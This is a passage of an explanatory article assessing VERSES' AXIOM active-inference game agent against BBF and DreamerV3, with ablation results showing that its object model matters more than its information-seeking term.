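| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

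AXIOM clearly works. In Gold and Hunt it scores around 200 while the other systems are still near or below zero, and it often reaches most of its reward rate within the first 5,000 steps. Its model has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. However, AXIOM takes longer per step than BBF. It updates its model in only 18 milliseconds but needs another 252 to 534 to plan, while BBF needs 135 in total. According to the paper, AXIOM matches or beats both rivals in every game, but in the paper's own table the full agent has the lowest score of the three in both Cross and Drive.

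AXIOM's success does not come from the information term. Its average score is higher without the term in eight of the ten games. Some of these differences, including those in Explode, Hunt and Jump, are small enough to be due to chance, but those in Cross and Drive are large compared with the variation between runs. Cross and Drive are also the two games in which the full agent loses to both rivals, and it beats them when the term is removed. Seeking information helps substantially only in Bounce.

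The paper explains that the information term can lead the agent into states that are informative but carry penalties. This happens because expected free energy gives information a fixed weight.

A defender could fairly reply that 10,000 steps is a short run. An agent that explores gives up reward early to earn more later, so a score that totals reward from the first step includes all of the early loss but only some of the later gain. A longer run, or a test of the trained agent with exploration switched off, might favour the full agent. Games with distant or well-hidden rewards might too, but the researchers deliberately left those out so that learning would not depend on difficult exploration.

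The other ablations suggest that the agent's performance depends on the structure of its model. Without merging, the score falls from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, because merging lets the agent generalise from single events, such as one penalty for letting a ball reach the bottom of the screen. If the researchers tell the agent in advance how close two objects must be to interact, it improves in nine games. The agent keeps a merger only if doing so lowers the expected free energy of its predictions about reward and motion. But the paper does not compare this criterion with any other, so the benefit may come from merging itself rather than from expected free energy.

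Without the information term, the agent still learns a model of objects and plans for reward. A reinforcement learning researcher would recognise it as a model-based agent with unusually good assumptions. BBF and DreamerV3 lacked those assumptions, so their low scores show the value of knowing about objects more than any weakness in reinforcement learning. Isolating the effect of active inference would require comparing two planners with the same object model, and the column without information gain comes close to providing that comparison.

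AXIOM is only indirect evidence about brains. Its designers took the idea of built-in knowledge about objects from research on how people learn, and its speed makes it more plausible that such knowledge helps people too. But a psychologist can accept that without accepting active inference, and the agent's mixture models are not meant to describe neurons.

VERSES also tested its agent on games it designed itself. The games consist of single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and seldom interact, as the model assumes. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand and have not yet tried the agent on complex games such as Minecraft. They have released the code for the agent and the games, so outsiders can run the longer tests and give other planners the same object model.
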